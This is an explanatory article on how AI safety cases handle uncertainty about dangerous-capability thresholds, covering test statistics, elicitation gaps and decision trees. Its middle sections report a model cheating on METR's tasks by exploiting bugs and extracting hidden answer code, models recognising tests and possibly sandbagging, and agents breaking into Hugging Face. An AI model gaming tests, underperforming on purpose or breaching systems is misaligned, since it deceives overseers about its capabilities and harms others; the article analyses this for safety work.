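# How safety cases represent uncertainty about whether an AI model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

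## What does a safety case say about a dangerous-capability threshold?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation, nuclear power, rail and defence write safety cases before big decisions, such as whether to build or license something. Since about 2024, researchers and governments have urged developers of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) to write them too, and by November 2026 at least one developer, OpenAI, had reported that it had started doing so.

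Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets out capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer therefore has to work out whether a model has reached a threshold before releasing it. Tests often don't settle this, and the developer then has to express its uncertainty in a form that a board, a regulator or the public can use.

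### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the objectives are met, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies.

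One sketch of a safety case covers an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is for the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence includes test reports, outside testers' findings and expert opinion on which levels of ability are dangerous. The scope allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

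A list of the tests a company ran would not qualify, because nothing in a list explains why those tests are enough. The burden of proof also lies with the developer: Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* adopts as its definition, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". (The institute is the British government body that tests frontier models.)

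Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people came to doubt that following design rules made companies examine the safety of their own systems. Critics argue that a good safety case is hard to write and review, so a bad one can give false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. Safety cases for AI are newer still, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate over them nascent.

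### The inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that monitoring and restrictions prevent the system from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended. A deference argument, for systems too complex for people to assess, is that credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in that order as models improved.

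A developer who reports that a model is below a capability threshold, and so needs no extra safeguards, is making an inability argument, even if no one writes the argument out. The AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote it out for one danger, cyberattack, and the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the steps.

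A safety case begins with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In one, for example, the AI system helps someone without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The list of risk models could be endless, so the case includes an argument that only the easiest harmful actions need checking, because a system that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage the harder ones.

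The author then turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous activity. In cybersecurity, these are capture-the-flag exercises, where the test-taker has to break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Expert opinion or baseline experiments have to show that the exercise is a fair stand-in for the attack.

The author then presents the evaluations. Some are automated, some are automated with a person watching, and some are uplift experiments, which measure how much a model raises a person's chance of success compared with working without it. The author also has to explain why the testing was good enough. This explanation should give reasons to think that the testers drew out what the model could do and that the model was not underperforming on purpose (sandbagging).

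If the model fails the proxy tasks, the argument is that it is unable to do them, so it cannot do the easiest harmful actions, let alone the harder ones, and releasing it therefore does not create an unacceptable cyber risk.

Clymer and colleagues add three conditions. The model should still fail after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at the tasks in question. It should also keep failing as the developer modifies it during the period of use. And the red team, the people who look for ways to cause harm with the model, should be about as good at finding them as real misusers would be. Clymer and colleagues think the last condition may be difficult to justify, since no red team will think of everything. Users can wrap a model in other software that makes it more capable, and the testers will probably not find the best version of that software for any given task.

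### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is easy to mistake for a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability or expected size of harm. Other industries have long had risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might cap the percentage-point increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

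The risk from a model depends not only on its ability but also on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared. Developers still use capability thresholds because ability is much easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues accept capability thresholds for now, but recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace the paths from ability to harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too great. They found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and not how likely that was. The terminology was also confusing, since OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" to mean limits on capability.

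OpenAI's more recent *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This specifies the size of the harm, but a risk threshold would also need a probability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The threshold is therefore defined by what a model can do, while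 the recommended argument is about the likelihood of harm. Neither the threshold nor the recommendation gives a number for "significantly".

Because the two kinds of limit differ, an inability argument needs to claim both that a model is below the threshold and that models below the threshold are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to justify the developer's thresholds as well as show that the developer obeyed them.

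### A yes-or-no question and a degree of belief

A policy of this kind requires extra safeguards only if a model is past the threshold, but the evidence rarely gives a clear yes or no. A model might solve some of the proxy tasks and fail others, experts might disagree about how closely those tasks resemble the real ones, and an honest tester might conclude only that the model is probably not past the threshold.

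The AI Security Institute regards its own safety case template as sound for systems with low enough capabilities, but argues that confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. This is because testers become less sure that the evaluations reflect real dangerous abilities, that the model is not sandbagging, and that the threshold is in the right place, since a system below it might still be unsafe. Thresholds can also be worded vaguely, so someone who knew everything about a model could still be unsure whether its help was "significant". Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

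Developers have expressed this uncertainty by saying they are "unable to rule out" a dangerous capability, meaning that they cannot conclude from the evidence that the model is below the threshold. In a set of hypothetical safety cases from 2024, Anthropic imagines a model for which the developers cannot rule out a catastrophic capability, and notes that the model may in fact lack it. A developer could therefore use the phrase whether it thinks the chance that its model is above the threshold is 5 per cent or 60 per cent. In either case it should put the stronger safeguards in place, because the burden is on the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. But the difference between 5 and 60 per cent matters a good deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on the safeguards, or whether another month of testing is worth the delay.

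### Argument trees and outcome trees

Safety cases usually include an argument tree, a diagram whose branches are reasons. Clymer and colleagues draw theirs in goal structuring notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Rectangles hold claims, and parallelograms hold the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones.

Risk analysts draw a different tree that looks much the same, but its branches are possible events. An event tree starts from an initial event and follows its possible consequences forward, while a fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Koessler and colleagues count both as standard forms of risk model.

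An example with invented numbers shows why it is unwise to read one as the other. Suppose the top claim is that a model gives no serious help to a non-expert attacking a power grid, and that four sub-claims support it:

- the red team found the easiest attack;
- the proxy tasks are no harder than that attack;
- the model fails the proxy tasks;
- the testers got the model's best performance out of it.

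The argument holds only if all four are true. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 66 per cent sure that the whole argument holds (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The other 34 per cent is the probability that the argument fails, which is different from the probability that the model is dangerous. For example, the testers may have missed some of the model's ability while the model is still nowhere near being useful to an attacker, in which case the argument fails but its conclusion is true.

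An outcome tree has one branch for the model being above the threshold and one for it being below, so the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, such as 10 and 90. The "above" branch then splits by whether anyone attempts an attack, and again by whether the safeguards stop them. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in harm gives the risk.

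Clymer and colleagues come close to mixing doubt about outcomes with doubt about the argument, since they let the safety case's author put a probability on each node of the argument diagram and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. This is reasonable for a node such as "AI system weights won't leave the server", which denies an outcome, so doubt about it is doubt about what will happen. (The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.) But doubt about the claim that testing was thorough weakens the grounds for a conclusion without showing how likely any particular harm is. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, deals with confidence in arguments of this sort.

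### Safety cases in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports, which the company commits to publishing every three to six months, rather than documents called safety cases. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models, plus any internal model that could pose significant further risk, and assesses the overall risk remaining after safeguards. The "strong argument" standard amounts to a safety case, but it is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For the risk that AI systems sabotage the work they are given, Anthropic expects the argument to rely at first on the systems' inability to do so. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the argument has to rely more on monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour.

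OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for how well it does tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover alignment training (getting the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring, but not deployment. These measures mostly support control and trustworthiness arguments. Inability arguments play little part, which is unsurprising because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months earlier.

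The scheme does include a formal way to raise doubts. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing every item on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The objection is fair, because a safety case, as defined above, has to explain why its measures are enough.

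By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

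InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes an OpenAI proposal that still uses thresholds. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity gives a definite number, but it does not directly measure anything dangerous that a model might do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is also hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

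## Why do tests leave doubt about which side of the threshold a model is on?

A developer making an inability argument infers what a model cannot do from the tests it failed, and this inference can go wrong in many ways. The testers may have run too few attempts, or got less out of the model than a determined user would. They may have chosen tasks that don't resemble the real activity, or that have become too easy for any capable model to fail. The result may depend on how they scored it, and the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Even perfect tests would leave doubt if the threshold were vaguely worded.

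### Too few attempts

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. It might still succeed on the eleventh. If p is the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually quote a 95 per cent upper limit, which is the value of p that would make such a run of failures only 5 per cent likely:

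(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26 per cent. After fifty failures and no successes, the limit is about 6 per cent. When the number of attempts, n, is above 30, the limit is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. By this rule, a tester who wants a limit of 1 per cent needs about 300 failures and no successes.

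An attacker can often try again, so even a low success rate may be enough to cause harm. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten of a tester's attempts, but an attacker who runs it fifty times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

Testers may run only ten attempts at a long task, which leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. That result gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the model's true success rate. AISI had given some earlier models only five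 full-length attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fail all five about one time in six. AISI says the samples in its cyber tests are too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

It is also easy to misread an upper limit of 26 per cent as a 26 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, or as the model's probable success rate. Calculating a probability requires a prior, which is a degree of belief held before the test. For example, someone might initially think a model is equally likely to succeed one time in five or never. After ten failures, they should put the chance that it succeeds one time in five at about 10 per cent. If they had started at 10 per cent, they should now put it at about 1 per cent.

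The statistics paper *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against avoiding this choice by using a supposedly uninformative prior, since different priors of that kind lead to conflicting conclusions. It also warns that a cautious upper limit may backfire if someone uses it as an estimate in a later decision. It recommends using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

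### The elicitation gap

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers gave it a fair chance to succeed. Testers often limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8 per cent of its shorter cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", a longer task, with a limit below 30 million.

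AISI also measured the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability (here 80 per cent). For the best current models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. A tester using only the smaller budget would have reported about a seventh of the time horizon found with the larger one. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. The gap between the two estimates is also wider for newer models, because they make better use of extra tokens.

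In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. They used simple methods that anyone could repeat, such as letting a model submit another answer, so their scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. Larger budgets helped a great deal in cybersecurity and mathematics, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget. A model that fails a test therefore does not necessarily have much more ability than it showed.

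However, when a score stops rising, the cause can still be unclear. The model may have reached its limit, or a restriction such as a cap on turns may have stopped it. McFadyen and colleagues ran some tests in which the model learned whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on benchmarks where the model could use it to guide further search. Someone attacking a computer often gets such feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while someone growing cells might wait days for it.

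A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that organises its work. Anthropic's system card (the published test report) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's score on one automated evaluation compared with the standard scaffold.

Developers can narrow the elicitation gap by putting more resources into testing, but the returns diminish. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Testers have to stop somewhere, and the developer has to judge how much more the model could do with further testing.

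### Tasks that are easier or harder than the real thing

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no active defenders, and the model starts with network access and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but AISI couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

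A proxy task can also be too hard, or hard for reasons unrelated to the capability it is meant to test. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which AISI built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which would have undermined any claim of inability based on the April failure.

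The mismatch is worst in biology, where most tests are written questions but the dangerous activity is laboratory work. Models already outscore experts on several of these tests. That might mean they can turn a novice into a competent virologist, or only that they're good at answering questions about virology.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous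 requests. Both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, against 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

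The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

The other results suggest some uplift. Participants with models did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper figure by coincidence.) This analysis gives an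 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped at all. It deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because the researchers added it after low completion rates had weakened the main result.

So the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out, though it makes a very large effect on a typical task look unlikely, at least for the models and people involved. The models were the best of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added only in the later weeks, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, so more practised users might have gained more. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against treating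 the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A very easy test can support an inability argument if the model fails it. But if a model just below the threshold and a model far above it would both score nearly 100 per cent, a score that high doesn't help determine which side of the threshold the model is on.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. For autonomous AI research, Anthropic had planned to rule out the next threshold easily if a model scored below certain levels, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company still judged the model to be below the threshold, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. It wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

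AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Removing the limit would show more accurately what the model can do, but success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare models, and accepts that the resulting figures are too low.

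### How the testers score the result

Two people can get very different figures from the same test runs. In June 2026, the research non-profit METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at 50 per cent reliability (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

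METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Someone who saw only the first row would think the answer lay between 5 and 40 hours, because that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it isn't a neutral compromise either.

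METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions as a result.

The right way to count cheating probably depends on the threshold. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it could do a researcher's job, so METR's usual rule makes sense for thresholds about automated research. But for a threshold about hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment looks a lot like the dangerous ability.

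### Models that recognise a test or hold back

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment but did not claim that the model had underperformed, and a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. But if a model does hold back, repeating the same test will produce more misleading failures, and the upper limit calculated earlier will shrink towards a value that is too low.

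Anthropic reports that its staff, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own test results this way, but it thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the threshold

More attempts reduce the doubt that comes from a small sample. Addressing the other problems requires larger budgets, more realistic or harder tasks, a scoring rule suited to the threshold, and ways of checking whether a model is holding back. Some of this work is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to do some of it well. Still, each of these doubts is about a fact, such as how often the model would succeed or how much it would help a novice, so a probability is a sensible way to express the doubt.

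Ambiguity about what the threshold means is a separate source of doubt. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, a question is well defined if, at least in principle, someone could determine the answer in a way that assessors would be sure to agree on. In practice, this means describing an experiment that would settle the question. Until the question is well defined, its ambiguity adds to the uncertainty in the answer.

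More precise measurement would not necessarily settle whether a model crosses Anthropic's threshold of being able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. If a trial like that of Hong and colleagues had a million participants and found that models raised the completion rate from 6.6 to 9 per cent, everyone would accept the numbers but could still disagree about whether the help was significant. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

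Their pooled estimate gives different probabilities that the mid-2025 models passed the threshold, depending on how "significant" is defined. If it means raising a novice's success rate on a typical task by at least a fifth, the probability is about 68 per cent. It falls to about 41 per cent if the rate must rise by at least half, and to about 13 per cent if it must at least double. These figures assume that the uncertainty around the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly reproduces the published 85.5 per cent probability of any benefit.

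All three figures come from the same 153 people. If a developer reported a 40 per cent chance of "significant" uplift without saying which definition it had used, readers could not tell whether it was unsure about the model or about what "significant" means. More testing would help if the uncertainty was about the model. If it was about the meaning, the developer has to choose a definition or give a separate probability for each one it considers reasonable.

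## How does a detailed decision tree represent the doubt?

Once a developer has settled what its threshold means, the remaining doubts are about facts, such as whether the testers got the best performance out of the model. A detailed decision tree gives each of these facts its own branch point, with a probability on every branch. It also includes the developer's possible choices and the loss from each combination of choice and fact.

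### Chance points and choice points

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008), a standard textbook, separates decision factors, which the decision-maker controls completely, from chance factors, which she cannot control at all. In a tree, a decision factor becomes a choice point, and its branches are the options, such as releasing a model with or without extra safeguards. A chance factor becomes a chance point, and its branches are the possible answers to a factual question, which must cover every possibility without overlapping.

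Probabilities further along a path are conditional, meaning they assume everything earlier on the path is true. The chance that a model is over a threshold is higher if the testing was poor than if it was good, and the tree has a separate place for each probability. McNamee and Celona argue that people find it hard to judge the probability of a single branch, and much harder to judge that of a whole path directly. Separate branches can also show what different people know. In the textbook's main example, a company president learns from the analysis how worried his production staff are about costs.

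Each path ends in a loss. To compare the options, the analyst starts at the ends of the paths and works back, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls "folding back". At a chance point she takes the average of the losses, weighted by their probabilities. At a choice point she keeps the option with the lowest average. For a single choice, this amounts to a formula in lecture slides from the University of Warwick (2017):

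expected loss of an option = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × loss from that option in that outcome)

### How event trees and fault trees differ

Event trees and fault trees are closely related to decision trees but have no choice points. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces fault trees to 1962, when Bell Labs combined decision trees with Boolean algebra, the logic of "and" and "or", for the American missile programme. A fault tree connects failures through gates. An AND gate requires all the failures below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree for AI-generated disinformation that destabilises an election. One of its AND gates joins the production of convincing fakes with the failure of human overseers to spot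 them.

An event tree instead sets out a sequence of events. In Touzet and colleagues' example, a developer releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used both kinds of tree in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of serious nuclear accidents. An appendix, *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), describes event trees as modified decision trees. The name changed because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions.

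Deciding whether to release a model involves a choice, so a decision tree suits it better than an event tree does. The facts in doubt also differ from those in an event tree. Whether the testers elicited a model's full ability is already true or false when the developer draws the tree, so the developer can put such chance points in any convenient order. Ragheb (2013) points out in *Event Tree Analysis* that the elements of a reactor's event tree are physical things that obey engineering principles, whereas a decision tree depends mainly on the analyst's skill and judgement. A tree about an AI model has no such physical parts, so its author has less to guide them.

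### A model that failed its proxy tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has failed its proxy tasks, but the developer has two doubts about the result. The developer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the testers elicited the model's full capability, and a 0.7 chance that the proxies are valid, meaning that a model able to do the dangerous activity would usually pass them. It treats the two doubts as independent, though a hurried team could easily get both the elicitation and the proxies wrong.

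If the elicitation was full and the proxies are valid, the developer puts the chance that the model is over the threshold at 2 per cent, to allow for bad luck in a small number of attempts. It raises the estimate to 10 per cent if only the proxies are invalid, 20 per cent if only the elicitation fell short, and 60 per cent if both are true.

```
Full elicitation?
├─ yes (0.8) ─ Proxies valid?
│              ├─ yes (0.7) ─ over threshold (0.02)   0.0112
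│              └─ no  (0.3) ─ over threshold (0.10)   0.0240
└─ no  (0.2) ─ Proxies valid?
               ├─ yes (0.7) ─ over threshold (0.20)   0.0280
               └─ no  (0.3) ─ over threshold (0.60)   0.0360

Total    0.0992
```

Each figure on the right is the product of the probabilities along its path, and together they add up to 9.9 per cent. The most probable combination, in which nothing went wrong with the testing, contributes 1.1 percentage points. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the paths on which elicitation fell short, although the developer thinks this is only 20 per cent likely. There is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the two assumptions behind the inability argument is false, but in most of those cases the model is still below the threshold.

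### Adding the choice

The developer can release the model as it is or add safeguards. Releasing a model over the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of 100, in units that put harm and expense on the same scale. The 100 is an average that allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model. Safeguards cost 5 whether or not the model needs them, and they cut the loss from a model over the threshold to 10. A model below the threshold causes no loss.

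The choice point goes at the left, and the whole diagram above hangs from each of its two branches. With a final split into "over" and "below", the full tree has 16 end points. Folding it back gives:

- release as it is: 0.0992 × 100 = 9.9
- add safeguards: 5 + 0.0992 × 10 = 6.0

The developer should therefore add the safeguards. The two options would be equally good at the probability p where 100p = 5 + 10p, which is 5/90, or about 5.6 per cent. This break-even probability depends only on the losses.

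It therefore matters whether a developer that is "unable to rule out" a capability puts the chance at 5 per cent or 60 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5.0 if the model is released without safeguards and 5.5 if it is released with them. At 60 per cent, the expected losses are 60 and 11. A developer whose policy requires safeguards in both cases is acting as though the harm were worse, or the loss from adding safeguards smaller, than in these calculations.

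That may be sensible. The Warwick slides justify minimising expected loss partly by arguing that good and bad luck should average out over many decisions, but a developer makes few releases of this kind and may not recover from one catastrophe. McNamee and Celona also warn that when the stakes are large, the expected value may not reflect what a gamble is worth to the person taking it. A simple way to allow for this is to weight the harm more heavily. Doubling both losses from a model over the threshold, to 200 and 20, halves the break-even probability to 2.8 per cent.

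### What more testing is worth

The developer might prefer to find out more before it chooses. The expected losses for each combination show when this would help:

| State of the testing | Probability | Release as it is | Add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation, valid proxies | 0.56 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Only the proxies invalid | 0.24 | 10 | 6 |
| Only elicitation fell short | 0.14 | 20 | 7 |
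| Both went wrong | 0.06 | 60 | 11 |

Safeguards are the better choice in every row except the top one. Information is valuable here only if it might lead the developer to leave the safeguards out.

Suppose the developer can check with certainty whether elicitation was full. If it was, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to 4.4 per cent. This is below the break-even, so the developer releases the model as it is, with an expected loss of 4.4. If elicitation fell short, the chance rises to 32 per cent, and the developer adds safeguards, with an expected loss of 8.2. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected loss is 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 8.2 = 5.16, compared with 5.99 for the best choice without the check. The check is therefore worth about 0.83, or a sixth of the cost of the safeguards. It might be worth more in practice, because a developer who learned that elicitation had fallen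 short could test the model again.

Although the developer is less sure of the proxies than of the elicitation, resolving the proxy doubt first is worth nothing, because the developer would add safeguards either way. The chance is 20 per cent if the proxies turn out to be invalid and 5.60 per cent if they turn out to be valid, which is still just above the break-even of 5.56 per cent.

The proxy check becomes useful once the developer has confirmed that elicitation was full. The chance is then 2 per cent with valid proxies and 10 per cent with invalid ones, and the break-even point lies between the two, so the check is worth 1.2. Resolving both doubts before choosing is worth about 1.8, more than twice the value of resolving elicitation alone. A developer who valued each check separately would underestimate the value of doing both.

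The tree also gives an upper limit on the value of any testing programme. If the developer could learn for certain whether the model was over the threshold, it would use safeguards only when needed, and its expected loss would be 0.0992 × 15, or about 1.5. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 4.5, and a real test is worth less because it can mislead. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that one of the main benefits of a risk model is that it can show where further evaluations would make the most difference.

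### Changing the numbers

The developer made up its mind about the 0.2 chance of poor elicitation without much to go on. A sensitivity analysis shows how much this matters, by varying one number while holding the others fixed:

| Number varied | Range | Chance the model is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that elicitation fell short | 0.1 to 0.4 | 7% to 15% |
| Chance that the proxies are invalid | 0.1 to 0.5 | 7% to 13% |
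| Chance over the threshold if both assumptions hold | 0.5% to 5% | 9% to 12% |
| Chance over the threshold if both fail | 30% to 90% | 8% to 12% |

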